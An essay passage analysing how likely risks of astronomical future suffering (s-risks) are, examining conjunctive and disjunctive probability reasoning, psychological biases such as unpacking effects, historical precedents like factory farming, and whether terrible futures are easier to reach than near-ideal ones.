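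People's tendency to overrate chains is compatible with the multiple-stage fallacy, because Bar-Hillel's participants did not estimate a probability for each stage and multiply the results. The same person could find a story too convincing and then calculate too small a probability for it.

Tversky and Kahneman argued that forecasting by imagining scenarios favours an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. If s-risks really can come about in many separate ways, they are more like the plan's failure, and people will tend to underestimate how likely they are.

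### The disjunction fallacy

Althaus and Gloor, in their article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, warn about a "disjunction fallacy". They say most people underestimate the probability that at least one of several events will happen, and even judge it less likely than one of those events on its own. They cite Bar-Hillel and Neter's *How Alike Is It Versus How Likely Is It* (1993).

Participants in that study read a short description of a case and ranked seven categories it might belong to. The list included pairs such as Brazil and South American country, or physics and natural science. Ranking Brazil as more probable than South America is a mistake, because Brazil is in South America. Bar-Hillel and Neter call this a disjunction fallacy because the larger category is made up of smaller ones (Brazil or Argentina or Peru, and so on). Some participants ranked the categories by probability,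 and others by which they would bet on, which they would predict, or which was most suitable. Calling Brazil more suitable, or preferring it as a more informative prediction, isn't necessarily a mistake. Yet participants ranked the smaller category above the larger one about equally often whichever criterion they used, which suggests they were judging how well it fitted the description.

The study supports only part of what Althaus and Gloor say. It shows that people sometimes rank one possibility as more likely than a class that contains it, but not that they underestimate the class. Someone who gives Brazil 40% and South America 30% may be overrating Brazil, underrating South America, or both. Bar-Hillel and Neter note that the conjunction and disjunction fallacies are formally the same error. A critic could therefore cite the same result as evidence that individual s-risk scenarios seem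 more likely than they are. Bar-Hillel's earlier bets are better evidence that people underrate alternatives.

Althaus and Gloor also quote the psychologists Robyn Dawes and Reid Hastie, who offer an explanation besides anchoring. Dawes and Hastie suggest that whatever makes people underestimate the individual events, such as difficulty imagining them, may also lower their estimate of the whole. That could well apply to s-risks, since few people have tried to imagine how a digital mind might suffer.

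*Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates, 1989) tested alternatives more directly, after earlier studies had disagreed about how common such errors were. In the first experiment, more than half of the 105 participants made at least one error on each problem. In the second, 174 students ranked the probability of events such as Syria and Israel signing a peace treaty by the end of the year, *The Cosby Show* finishing the season among the ten highest-rated programmes, and at least one of the two happening. They made errors more than 80% of the time. Changing "A or B" to "A or B, or both" made no clear difference, so the students had not simply taken "or" to exclude both.

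Students most often ranked "A or B" between A and B, as if they were averaging the two. If people do this with s-risks, adding a far-fetched route to a plausible one will make astronomical suffering seem less likely, although another route can never lower its probability. However, the peace treaty and the television programme were unrelated, and people may be less inclined to average several routes to the same outcome. *Naive probability* (2015) reports experiments in which people gave numerical estimates for real possibilities instead of rankings, and their figures for "A and B" and "A or B" were also inconsistent with their figures for A and B.

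### Listing the ways something could happen

People also judge an outcome differently depending on how much of it someone spells out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault trees*, showed experienced mechanics a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with seven main branches that included the battery, the ignition, the fuel system and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Another group saw the diagram with three branches missing. The cases from those branches should have gone into "all other problems", but that category grew only about half as much as it should have. Splitting a branch in two also made the problem it covered seem more important.

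Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a general explanation. They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can seem unequally likely. For instance, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" than to death from "natural causes". Tversky and Koehler call this kind of elaboration unpacking. In their theory, the judged probability of A as against B is:

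s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) is the support for A, or how strong the evidence for A seems under a particular description. Suppose "astronomical suffering" has support of 2 and "no astronomical suffering" has 98. The judged probability of astronomical suffering is then 2%. If naming three routes to it raises its support to 6, the probability rises to 6 ÷ 104, or 5.8%. If a critic then names enough safeguards to double the support on the other side to 196, the probability falls to 3%. These numbers are invented, but Tversky and Koehler found both effects in their experiments.

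Participants might have taken the mention of heart disease as a hint that it was especially common. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. A phone number gives no such hint, yet the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. But later experiments by other psychologists found that unpacking a category into untypical examples can lower its judged probability, so opening a list of s-risks with the strangest ones may be a mistake.

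An advocate can make astronomical suffering sound more likely by dividing the routes to it more finely, even though this doesn't change the actual probability. For example, exploited digital workers and sentient simulations could count as two routes, or as one in which people run digital minds without caring how they feel. But a critic who presents only the five-step chain leaves out the spread of wildlife, and readers may not notice, much as the mechanics did not fully notice the missing branches.

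### What carries over to the far future

None of these experiments concerned the far future, but there is little reason to think people would judge it any better, since they have no outcomes to learn from. Suppose someone gives a probability of 3% to a detailed story in which two AI systems fail to reach a deal and one creates vast suffering, but only 1% to astronomical suffering of any kind. Critics will say the story's details misled this person into making the first estimate too high, and defenders will say the person forgot the other routes and made the second too low. Both could be right, since the true probabilities might be 0.5% for the story and 2% for astronomical suffering as a whole. Experiments like those on Linda and Poland can't determine the true probabilities.

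The measured effects are also fairly small compared with the disagreement about s-risks. Mentioning Poland raised the forecasters' average by a factor of about three, and mentioning an earthquake raised the students' by about 40%. Published comparisons between s-risks and extinction differ by a factor of about 100. Vivid detail could account for some of that gap, but probably not most of it unless its effect is much larger for events nobody has seen.

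Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but they object to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. For s-risks, a better method would be to ask one group for the probability of astronomical suffering with no examples, and to ask another after showing them a list of routes to it and a list of safeguards against it. If the answers were 1% and 5%, the lists alone would have changed the estimate by a factor of five.

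## Do many routes make astronomical suffering likely?

Showing people a list of routes to astronomical suffering may raise their estimate of its probability, but their original estimate might have been too low or too high. Defenders of work on s-risks think people's original estimates are usually too low, because there are many routes and only one has to happen. How much having many routes raises the probability depends on what the routes have in common and on the probability of the most likely one.

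### How the reply developed

Althaus and Gloor made an early version of this argument, perhaps the first, in a 2016 article for the Center on Long-Term Risk. They called it a "disjunctive prediction" that creating extremely powerful agents with alien values and no compassion might lead to vast suffering. They argued that such an agent would have many possible ways of pursuing its goals, and that if even one useful way involved vast suffering, the agent would take it without hesitation. They found weak support for this in evolution, which also lacks moral concern and has produced a great deal of misery among wild animals. They concluded that the probability of at least one bad scenario "may be fairly high" even if each scenario is improbable.

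In this version, every route requires powerful and uncaring agents to exist first. Baumann dropped that condition in 2017 and wrote that s-risks in general can come about in "any number of unrelated ways". Some need neither AI nor artificial minds, and he gives the spread of wildlife as an example. He added that unforeseen scenarios could make up a significant part of the risk, since medieval knights could not have conceived of the atomic bomb and people today may be just as bad at imagining the far future.

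In 2018 Gloor linked the routes to causes of suffering that already exist, including economic competition, hatred of outsiders, indifference, war and sadism. He also mapped how the future could branch into s-risks. He asked readers not to call the map "the likely future", because some of the scenarios might be highly improbable and he had been looking for things that could go wrong. When a reader asked whether anyone had put probabilities on the branches, he said nobody had done so in any principled way.

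The Center for Reducing Suffering later made the strongest version of the claim, arguing that there are "many independent pathways" to catastrophic suffering and that they "do not all stand or fall together". Even if digital minds were impossible, people could still exploit animals on an industrial scale or live under authoritarian control. The Center concludes that "we must win every way" to avoid an s-risk.

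Later versions of the argument draw a more cautious conclusion from a bolder premise. Althaus and Gloor thought the probability of astronomical suffering might be fairly high, whereas Baumann and the Center for Reducing Suffering argue only that it is not negligible. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad uses the term "nontrivial probability gambit" for arguments that try to establish only a non-negligible probability when the stakes are enormous. Such a probability is easier to defend than a high one, but astronomical suffering could still be very unlikely.

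### Shared steps, then at least one route

Right after calling the routes unrelated, Baumann argues that "all the underlying assumptions are plausible". Most of the routes share these assumptions: technology keeps improving, space settlement becomes feasible, and those in power may not care enough about the powerless. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Facing Up to the Worst* lists a permanent global dictatorship, sadists with advanced technology, escalating conflict between AI systems, and the exploitation of artificial minds, then points out that a dystopia is an s-risk only if the suffering is also astronomical in scale, for example because it spreads to other planets. Even a route nobody has imagined would share this further assumption, because astronomical scale is part of the definition.

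Most real dangers have this structure, in which some conditions must all hold and others are alternatives. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's six premises about AI, which must all hold, with an argument by Nate Soares that any of several conditions could lead to catastrophe. It treats both as simplifications, since a disaster might happen if two conditions hold together or if a third holds alone. Astronomical suffering is most naturally modelled as a set of shared steps followed by at least one of several routes, so its probability is the probability of the shared steps multiplied by the chance that at least one route then follows.

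Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shared steps together have a probability of 0.4 and that there are four routes:

| Route | Probability, given the shared steps |
|---|---|
| Exploited digital workers | 0.02 |
| Conflict between powerful agents | 0.01 |
| Spread of wildlife | 0.01 |
| Cruel rulers | 0.005 |

The answer depends partly on how often the routes occur together:

| Relation between the routes | At least one, given the shared steps | Overall probability |
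|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 4.5% | 1.8% |
| They are independent | 4.43% | 1.77% |
| They overlap completely | 2% | 0.8% |

If the routes never occur together, the total probability is the sum of their probabilities. If they overlap completely, every future with one of the three less likely routes also contains exploited digital workers, so those three add nothing to the total. If the routes are independent, the total is slightly more than double the probability of exploited digital workers alone.

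The total probability is at most the probability of the likeliest route multiplied by the number of routes. Six routes can therefore make the total at most six times as high as the likeliest route's probability, and only if they are equally likely and never coincide. A sixfold increase could matter a good deal to someone deciding where to give money, but it makes the outcome likely only if one of the routes was already fairly likely. Ten routes with a probability of one in a million each give a total of at most one in 100,000, and it would take about 10,000 of them to reach 1%. Such small risks may still deserve attention. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely try to prevent, or insure against, dangers with a probability of one in a million.

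The total in this example also cannot exceed 40%, however many routes someone adds, because that is the probability of the shared steps. Those steps are easy to forget, because someone estimating how likely a civilisation is to exploit its digital workers will naturally picture a civilisation that already has some. Adding up estimates that take the shared steps for granted gives about 4.4%, which is two and a half times too high.

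Having to "win every way" may also be easier than it sounds. With these numbers, a civilisation that has passed all the shared steps still avoids all four routes about 96% of the time. Whether that is reassuring depends on how bad the outcomes would be in the other 4% of cases.

The original five-step chain already allows for several routes. Its fourth step, "harmful values or conflict", covers cruelty, indifference and failed bargaining, so multiplying the chain's result of 1.25% by the number of routes would count most of them twice. The chain leaves out the spread of wildlife, however. If that route added half a percentage point, the total would be about 1.75%.

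### Do the routes stand or fall together?

The Center for Reducing Suffering is right that the routes do not all depend on digital minds, but most would disappear or carry less risk if such minds were impossible. In the four-route example, if only the spread of wildlife remained, the total would fall by more than three-quarters, from about 1.8% to 0.4%. Factory farms and authoritarian governments could also exist without digital minds, but each might cause too little suffering on a single planet to count as an s-risk.

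The routes are correlated insofar as they share steps. All of them fail if the shared steps fail, and each becomes two and a half times as likely as before if a civilisation completes those steps.

Some links between the routes are weaker. *Risk factors for s-risks* borrows an idea from disaster prevention and proposes looking for conditions that would make s-risks more likely or more severe, as bad governance can make the damage from an earthquake much worse. This seems less speculative than studying individual scenarios. Many such conditions would affect several routes. For example, a society that doesn't care about powerless beings is more likely to exploit digital minds, and probably also to seed planets with animals without considering how they will live.

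A common cause of this kind makes a long chain more likely than multiplying the average probabilities suggests. It has the opposite effect on a set of alternatives. Suppose there are four routes, each with an average probability of 10%, but in one world out of five people are indifferent and each route has a probability of 40%. In the other worlds each has a probability of 2.5%. If the routes were independent, the chance of at least one would be 34%. The correct figure is:

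0.2 × (1 − 0.6⁴) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.975⁴) = 0.25

The chance is only 25% because the routes mostly occur in the indifferent worlds, where several tend to happen at once. A defender who appeals to a common cause to strengthen a chain should therefore accept that it weakens the argument from many routes. It usually weakens that argument only slightly if each route is unlikely, since two of them would seldom have happened together anyway.

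Some routes may be substitutes for one another. In an online discussion of factory farming, one animal advocate put the probability that consciousness requires biology at about 15%. The advocate expected that, in that case, self-copying space probes would carry genetic material and seed other planets with living civilisations. Learning that consciousness requires biology would then rule out the digital routes but make a biological one more likely. Such substitutes bring the probability of at least one route closer to the sum of the separate probabilities, and they are the best support for the claim that one route can fail without the others failing too.

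### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

One online writer has described a "reverse multiple-stage fallacy". Someone commits it by dividing an outcome into many ways it could happen, slightly overestimating the probability of each, and adding up the estimates, which makes almost any outcome look likely if there are enough routes.

Proportional errors compound when someone multiplies the probabilities of steps but not when they add the probabilities of routes, so the two cases aren't exact mirror images. If someone underestimates the probability of each of ten steps by 10% in relative terms, the product is only about 35% of what it should be. If they overestimate the probability of each of ten routes by 10%, the sum is 10% too high, and it would still be 10% too high with a hundred routes.

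People who are reluctant to assign very small probabilities can greatly overestimate the combined risk. Suppose there are 20 independent routes, each with a true probability of 0.1%. The chance that at least one occurs is about 2%. Someone who assigns 2% to each route, thinking that is small enough, will get 33%. Probably few readers would object to giving 2% to one strange scenario, even though it is 20 times too high. Most people have little feeling for the difference between one in fifty and one in a thousand, at least for events that have never happened.

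The writer who described this fallacy also noticed that people rarely calculate the total probability. They say that the case for something "is disjunctive" and leave the overestimate implicit. Much of the writing on s-risks does this. Baumann and the Center for Reducing Suffering argue that many improbable routes can add up to a non-negligible probability, but neither says how improbable the routes are. The case would be equally disjunctive whether the total were 5% or one in ten million. Critics who only call s-risks "speculative" haven't multiplied the probabilities of the assumptions either.

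### One route or several?

Anyone who adds up the probabilities of the different routes has to decide what counts as a separate route. The Center for Reducing Suffering lists a permanent global dictatorship and the sadistic use of advanced technology as separate examples, but a sadistic dictator belongs to both.

The reader who asked Gloor about probabilities admitted to treating the outcomes on Gloor's map, and the happy ones he could have added, as roughly equally likely. The answer then depends on how Gloor divided the outcomes into boxes. One box covered all futures in which no single AI system takes control, including those run by humans, those in which humans use AI as a tool, and those in which many AI systems compete. Gloor himself called it a somewhat unnatural category. If he had split it into three boxes, this reader would have given those futures three times as much weight relative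 to the others.

Overlap is easier to handle if each new route counts only for what it adds to the earlier ones:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A)

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a lasting dictatorship causes astronomical suffering and a 1% chance that sadists with advanced technology do, but in four-fifths of the cases involving sadists, they are the dictators already counted. The second route then adds only 0.2 percentage points, for a total of 1.2%. Counting only what each route adds also means that a route can be split into a dozen variants without changing the total.

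Unforeseen routes to astronomical suffering are impossible to count. Any list of routes is surely incomplete, so the unforeseen ones must add something to the probability, but not necessarily much. Ten thousand of them could together be less likely than one known route. How much they should change the estimate depends on how much to trust the model, and any adjustment should also account for unforeseen safeguards.

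### What has already happened

Having many routes isn't enough, so defenders need a reason to think that at least one is reasonably probable. Their best reason is that people and nature have already caused suffering on a huge scale, by mechanisms that still exist. The Center for Reducing Suffering cites deliberate harm by tyrants and terrorists, harm from expedience and indifference in factory farming and the brutality of war, and harm without any agent from predation, starvation and disease. Slavery is another example of suffering on this scale.

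Factory farming is the most useful precedent because it didn't require anyone to want animals to suffer. West (2017), in *An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good*, explains that farmers once had to let chickens outside some of the time to prevent vitamin D deficiencies. Once manufacturers could synthesise vitamins, farmers could keep chickens indoors for their whole lives, and antibiotics allowed them to pack the birds tightly together. Baumann concludes that technological capacity and indifference are enough to cause a moral catastrophe.

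When people had power over beings whose suffering was profitable or convenient to ignore, they often ignored it. This is decent evidence that it wouldn't take a bizarre coincidence for a powerful civilisation to mistreat minds that are useful to it. In the four-route example, if the civilisation has digital workers and nothing outside it prevents their exploitation, a probability of one in a million that they are exploited would be hard to defend.

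But history supports only one part of the calculation. There is no precedent for settling another star system or for creating a digital mind that can suffer, so factory farming gives no reason to raise the probability of those steps. Defenders also choose their precedents because they turned out badly. A search for sources of mass suffering leaves out technologies that reduced it, such as the tractor, which spared many horses and mules from being worked and beaten. A fair estimate would need a count of how often new technology has increased suffering out of all the times it could have, and nobody has made one.

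### Scale and moral progress

A critic can accept all the historical examples and still doubt that anything similar will happen on an astronomical scale. DiGiovanni acknowledges that catastrophes on that scale are unprecedented. The worst events in history happened on one planet and involved billions of animals, whereas the larger s-risks could involve trillions of times as many victims. The difference is too large for a small extrapolation from past events to show that such s-risks are likely.

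Gloor suggested that suffering risks might follow a power law, a pattern in which very large events are rare but account for most of the harm. If so, the absence of a third world war so far is only mildly reassuring. But extrapolating from such a curve doesn't make astronomical suffering likely. If the chance of a catastrophe exceeding a given size falls with the square root of that size, a catastrophe a trillion times larger than factory farming would be a million times less likely than one the size of factory farming. A past pattern would also be a poor guide to a civilisation with new kinds of minds and the energy of whole stars, so defenders have to argue for those conditions directly. The Center for Reducing Suffering has also published a caution that, even if extreme events dominate, most future suffering need not come from one source or a few.

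The critic also replies that the mechanisms are weakening. Besides expecting painless methods to become the cheapest, West thinks people will pay a little to avoid cruelty. Some shoppers pay extra for chocolate made without slave labour, but no comparable group pays extra for chocolate made with it. One of West's readers gave moral concern a larger role, arguing that people started working on cultured meat because they cared about farmed animals, and that changing ethical views mattered more than industrialisation in the movement to abolish slavery. Another found the change slow and patchy, since there were about 30 million slaves in the world in 2017, compared with 3 million in the United States at the peak of slavery there. Because this compares the whole world with one country, it doesn't show that slavery has grown, but it does show that a great deal of it survived abolition.

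Factory farming may be the best test, because people disagree about whether AI will end it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog guessed that there was an 80% chance that advanced AI would lead to cultivated meat, which is grown from cells, and a 70% chance that this meat would then displace factory farms, for a combined chance of 56%. *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* keeps the 80% but lowers the 70% to 40%, for a combined chance of 32%. The essay argues that AI would also make ordinary meat extremely cheap. If a year's supply of either kind cost a rich person about $10, they would choose whichever they preferred, and only 13% of consumers currently say they would prefer cultivated meat.

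Even if factory farming survives, it may not spread. The 32% figure rests on the assumption that humans as we know them will continue to exist, which many people working on AI safety don't expect. Matt Reardon, who thinks AI will make factory farms obsolete, argues that farming animals across the stars would require a pathological attachment to tradition when matter and energy would have far better uses. One reader pointed out that a company mining Venus would send robots, which don't eat meat, but added that political pressure might force it to send people anyway, much as American ports have had to pay dock workers whose jobs were automated. These replies suggest that factory farming is much less likely to spread to other stars than to continue on Earth.

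Baumann accepts that the optimistic argument has some merit, but points out that it doesn't apply to suffering caused by malice or escalating conflict. He adds that even if a smaller fraction of beings suffered, the number could still rise as the population grew. West's optimism is a much better reply to the narrow kind of s-risk, a future worse than extinction, than to the broad kind. Moral progress may only have to reach most of the people who can create minds to prevent a future worse than extinction, but it has to reach almost all of them, including the careless and the cruel, to prevent an s-risk in the broad sense.

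## Are very bad futures easier to reach than very good ones?

According to the conjunctive critique, astronomical suffering would require too many things to go wrong together. Some defenders of work on s-risks reply that a wonderful future would require too many things to go right together, while a single large failure could be enough for a terrible one.

### Many goods or one failure

David Althaus made the argument briefly in an online discussion in 2017. He wrote that a very good future must eliminate or greatly reduce pain, boredom, injustice, loneliness and death, while a dystopia needs only one of several things, such as sadistic programmers, a failure of AI safety or a totalitarian takeover. He anticipated the objection that one well-designed AI system could achieve everything a very good future requires, and replied that designing such a system would also require many things to go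 right.

The comparison is a little unfair, because any one item on Althaus's list of failures would spoil a utopia but would lead to astronomical suffering only in a civilisation that already had the room and minds for it. Althaus also remarked that even an untalented writer can invent a convincing dystopia, whereas hardly anyone can describe a utopia in detail. That is weak evidence, since dystopias may just make better stories.

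Althaus and Gloor had already compared reaching a very good future to hitting a bull's-eye, in their article for the Center on Long-Term Risk. They still expected happiness to exceed suffering if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally, perhaps by quite a lot, though not by the factor of a million that some prominent effective altruists had suggested to them. They were less optimistic about the median future, because most of the expected happiness comes from a few unlikely futures with enormous amounts of it. To use invented numbers, if 3 out of 100 possible futures have a value of +1,000, 37 have +1 and 60 have −1, the average is almost +30 but the median is −1.

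The same article and DiGiovanni's guide use the asymmetry mainly to argue that s-risks may be easier to prevent than utopia is to achieve. DiGiovanni reasons that a massive increase in suffering is easier to avert because it is a relatively simple condition. This is in tension with the claim that there are many routes to astronomical suffering, since preventing it would mean blocking all of them. But partial success is worth more in prevention, because blocking one route lowers the risk even if the others stay open, while securing one of the many goods that a utopia needs may achieve little without the rest.

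### Gloor's ratio

In 2018 Gloor estimated that, if a civilisation settles space, a near-ideal future is about 40 times less likely than the vast range of futures with much less happiness, which gives it a probability of roughly 2.4%. By "near-ideal" he meant a future with close to the greatest possible amount of happiness, though it may include some suffering. His own reasoning suggested a factor of about 100, but he lowered it because other people were more optimistic. He said he might raise the probability to as much as 10% if, for example, many countries outlawed factory farming within a few decades or leading powers reached a far-reaching agreement on AI.

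The larger group in this ratio includes every settled future that is much less happy than the ideal, and many of those could be quite pleasant, so the ratio does not mean that terrible futures are 40 times as likely as wonderful ones. In Gloor's example of a really bad future, 90% of an astronomical population suffers moderately, the other 10% suffers severely or unbearably, and there is little or no happiness. He thought that futures this bad were also very rare, because most futures with a lot of suffering would have some islands of happiness, or would be mostly happy with islands of suffering.

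He was pessimistic partly because he thought there were many more distinct kinds of terrible future than of ideal future. But the number of kinds, like the number of boxes on his map of scenarios, depends on how finely someone divides them.

Gloor himself makes the opposite case in a comment under the essay, replying to the reader who had asked about probabilities. He wrote that very good outcomes seem a lot more likely than very bad ones because a future civilisation would want to bring them about, whereas a very bad outcome would require things to go wrong "in very specific ways". He thought most opinions were defensible about moderately good and moderately bad futures. So one of the main defenders of work on s-risks accepts a form of the conjunctive critique for the worst outcomes. This is consistent with his ratio, since near-ideal futures could have a probability of 2.4%, the very worst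 ones 0.1%, and everything in between the remaining 97.5%.

### Value as a product

The philosopher William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays published by the research organisation Forethought, is the fullest treatment so far of the idea that great futures are hard to reach. In "No Easy Eutopia", MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse define a eutopia as a future at least 90% as good as the best one humanity could feasibly reach. They argue that only a narrow range of futures comes anywhere near this.

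They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people who are free to live as they like, with hardly any suffering among animals or digital minds. Even this might miss almost everything of value. If value grows in proportion to the number of happy lives, a perfect civilisation that fills only the Milky Way achieves about one 20-billionth of what is possible, because some 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Other flaws would be harder to notice. Perhaps blissful minds without friendship or knowledge are worth very little, or switching off a contented program is as bad as killing someone. Moral views differ on which of these are flaws, so no choice is safe on all of them.

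MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the problem with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average factor is 0.5, but the expected value of the future is:

0.5⁵ = 0.03

Three-quarters of futures have a value below 0.034, and fewer than 1 in 1,000 get above 0.5. One low score is enough to make a future's value low. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on five factors but 0.03 on a sixth has an average score of 0.78 and a value of only 0.02. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a person whose life is going well in every respect except for severe depression.

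The result depends heavily on the factors being independent. A society that gets one moral question right is probably more likely to get others right. In the extreme case where all five factors always have the same score, the expected value rises from 0.03 to 0.17, and about 13% of futures have a value above 0.5. Defenders of s-risk work who object when critics multiply unconditional probabilities should be just as suspicious when multiplying many factors makes utopia look unlikely.

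*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls it a major mistake to restrict the model's factors to numbers above zero, since humanity could produce a future of negative value by spreading suffering wildlife, giving digital minds no moral consideration or punishing wrongdoers excessively. The model does leave out such futures, but MacAskill explains in his introduction that the series is mostly about making good futures better rather than avoiding ones worse than nothing.

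Allowing negative factors would not repair the model, because two negative numbers multiply to a positive one, and two moral disasters would then make a good future. Suffering needs a term of its own:

value = product of the good factors − disvalue of the suffering

The product can be small whatever the size of the second term. The common-sense utopia could score close to zero on the product and still contain almost no suffering. A comment in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing such futures as barren or hollow. Even today's world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could. Most futures may therefore fall far short of the best without most of them containing astronomical suffering. MacAskill expects people to create bad things less often than they miss opportunities to create good ones.

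### What people and machines aim at

A rare kind of outcome can still be easy to reach if people aim for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of the best possible. He raised his estimate to between 5% and 10% because of arguments about how people might aim at the good or reach it through bargaining.

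The main argument against the asymmetry is that people are more likely to deliberately pursue extremely good futures than extremely bad ones, since hardly anyone wants vast suffering for its own sake. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that when people care about what happens to others, they mostly want good things for them. Future generations will probably also know more, have more time to reflect and have better tools for cooperation. Paul Christiano has similarly argued that how good a world is depends mostly on how much effort goes into making it good.

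An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that near-ideal futures make up one in a million of all possible futures and terrible ones make up one in a thousand. If nobody aimed at anything, a terrible future would be a thousand times more likely. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that whoever controls the future aims at a near-ideal one and a 0.1% chance that they aim at a terrible one, and that either attempt succeeds half the time. In all other cases chance decides:

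P(near-ideal) ≈ 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%

P(terrible) ≈ 0.001 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.14%

The near-ideal future is now more than 30 times as likely as the terrible one. These numbers are invented, but almost any plausible tendency to aim at good outcomes would matter more than the number of possible futures of each kind.

The calculation assumes that failed attempts at a good future are no more dangerous than having no aim. DiGiovanni's worry about AI systems that almost have humane values is a reason to doubt this. If one failed attempt in twenty ends in a terrible future, the chance of such a future rises by 0.25 percentage points to about 0.39%. The near-ideal future is then only about 13 times as likely.

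In a 2021 reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, DiGiovanni accepted that their conclusion is probably right for someone who gives happiness and suffering similar weight, but he thought they were too optimistic about what future agents will do. They had assumed that future agents will spend 40 times as many resources on altruistic aims as on aims directly opposed to them. (Gloor's 40 is a separate figure that compares probabilities.) DiGiovanni put the ratio at 10 to 1 at most, partly because people can increase suffering while trying to help, for instance by spreading life without making sure it goes well. He pointed out that someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to prevent any large increase in human-caused suffering would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was still to come.

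Even at the more optimistic ratio of 40 to 1, about 2.4% of the resources in question go to harmful aims, and at 10 to 1 about 9% do. Since these are averages over possible futures, they could reflect a little deliberate harm in most futures or a great deal in a few. If much of that harm is suffering, a small share of an astronomical civilisation's resources would be enough for an s-risk in the broad sense. The argument from good intentions therefore gives much stronger support to the claim that happiness will predominate than to the claim that suffering will be rare.

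MacAskill and Moorhouse think that trade between groups with different values could produce enormous benefits, but they also worry about threats. If carrying out threats takes up 1% of all resources, and each unit of those resources does as much harm as it could have done good, the future loses only about 2% of its value. But if the harm counts 100 times as much, the future as a whole has negative value.

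### Is suffering easier to produce than happiness?

Some people think that a very good future requires many different goods, while intense suffering alone is enough to make a future very bad. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who compares a world containing only intense mindless pleasure with one containing only intense physical pain. Hurka thinks the world of pleasure may be good but surely isn't very good, whereas the world of pain is very bad. Many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them nothing but pleasant experiences, because they also want real friendships and achievements. On this view, a future with only some of these goods wouldn't make up for much suffering.

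DiGiovanni adds that this view fits badly with relying on future agents to aim at good outcomes. If the things worth having are complicated, producing them may take far more resources than producing simple pleasure. He concludes that people who think value is complicated should consider most non-ideal futures worse than nothing, since those futures contain a significant amount of suffering and few of the complicated goods. But the critic disputes that most non-ideal futures contain that much suffering. The complexity of value affects how bad a future with a given amount of suffering is, but it doesn't make the suffering more likely.

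Complicated things don't always take more resources to make. A novel is much more complicated than a blank book of the same size but uses no more paper. In the discussion Althaus contributed to, one participant argued that human values are harder to satisfy than to violate, because pain alone can make a life terrible. Another replied that whatever people need besides pleasure might be hard to specify but take very little matter or energy to provide.

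Christiano, who guessed in the same discussion that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than extinction, thought there was probably a more than 25% chance that good experiences can be produced as efficiently as bad ones. He noted that future minds, even ones quite similar to ours, might differ from us in ways that allow happiness to be produced much more efficiently. People's experience of pain and pleasure reflects what helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, so it may be a poor guide to minds that somebody designs. That leaves a substantial chance that suffering takes fewer resources to produce than happiness, but nobody has measured the resources either requires in a digital mind.

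If neither happiness nor suffering is easier to produce, Althaus and Gloor admit that processes that don't care about feelings could produce either by accident. An indifferent AI system might run programs that happen to enjoy their work, just as evolution has produced some happy animals. Althaus and Gloor reply that anyone who gives suffering somewhat more weight than happiness should still expect such processes to do more harm than good. They also think that more arrangements of matter count as severe suffering than as something people would value highly. The first reply is reasonable, but the second has the same weakness as other arguments from counting, because an AI system doesn't choose its programs at random. Accidental happiness could make a future better overall, but it can't prevent an s-risk in the broad sense.

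### Four kinds of future

Much of the disagreement comes from treating every future that isn't wonderful as terrible. It helps to separate four kinds:

| Kind of future | Example | Is one failure enough? | Is it an s-risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-ideal | Close to the greatest possible happiness across many galaxies | No, nearly everything has to go right | Only if the remaining suffering is astronomical |
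| Mediocre | A common-sense utopia around one star | Yes, missing one important good can be enough | No |
| Mixed | An astronomical population in which 99% live very well and 1% suffer greatly | Yes, if the failure is large enough | Yes, in the broad sense |
| Extremely bad | An astronomical population in which nearly everyone suffers | No, because happiness has to be almost absent too | Yes, in both senses |

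The product model mainly shows that mediocre futures are more likely than near-ideal ones. Althaus's argument that one failure is enough works best for mixed futures, because a civilisation can do almost everything well and still neglect a group of minds somewhere. It works badly for extremely bad futures because, much like near-ideal ones, they require many conditions to hold at once. To fill an astronomically large civilisation with misery, someone or something has to keep happiness out of almost every part of it.

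If ten settlements develop independently, each with an 80% chance of treating its minds well and a 20% chance of letting them suffer, the chance that all ten turn out well is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. At least one therefore goes badly 89% of the time. But the chance that more than half go badly is about 0.6%, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten million. If each settlement is large enough for its suffering to count as astronomical, an s-risk in the broad sense is very likely even though a future dominated by suffering is very unlikely. The 20% is invented, however, and at 0.1% an s-risk of either kind would be improbable.

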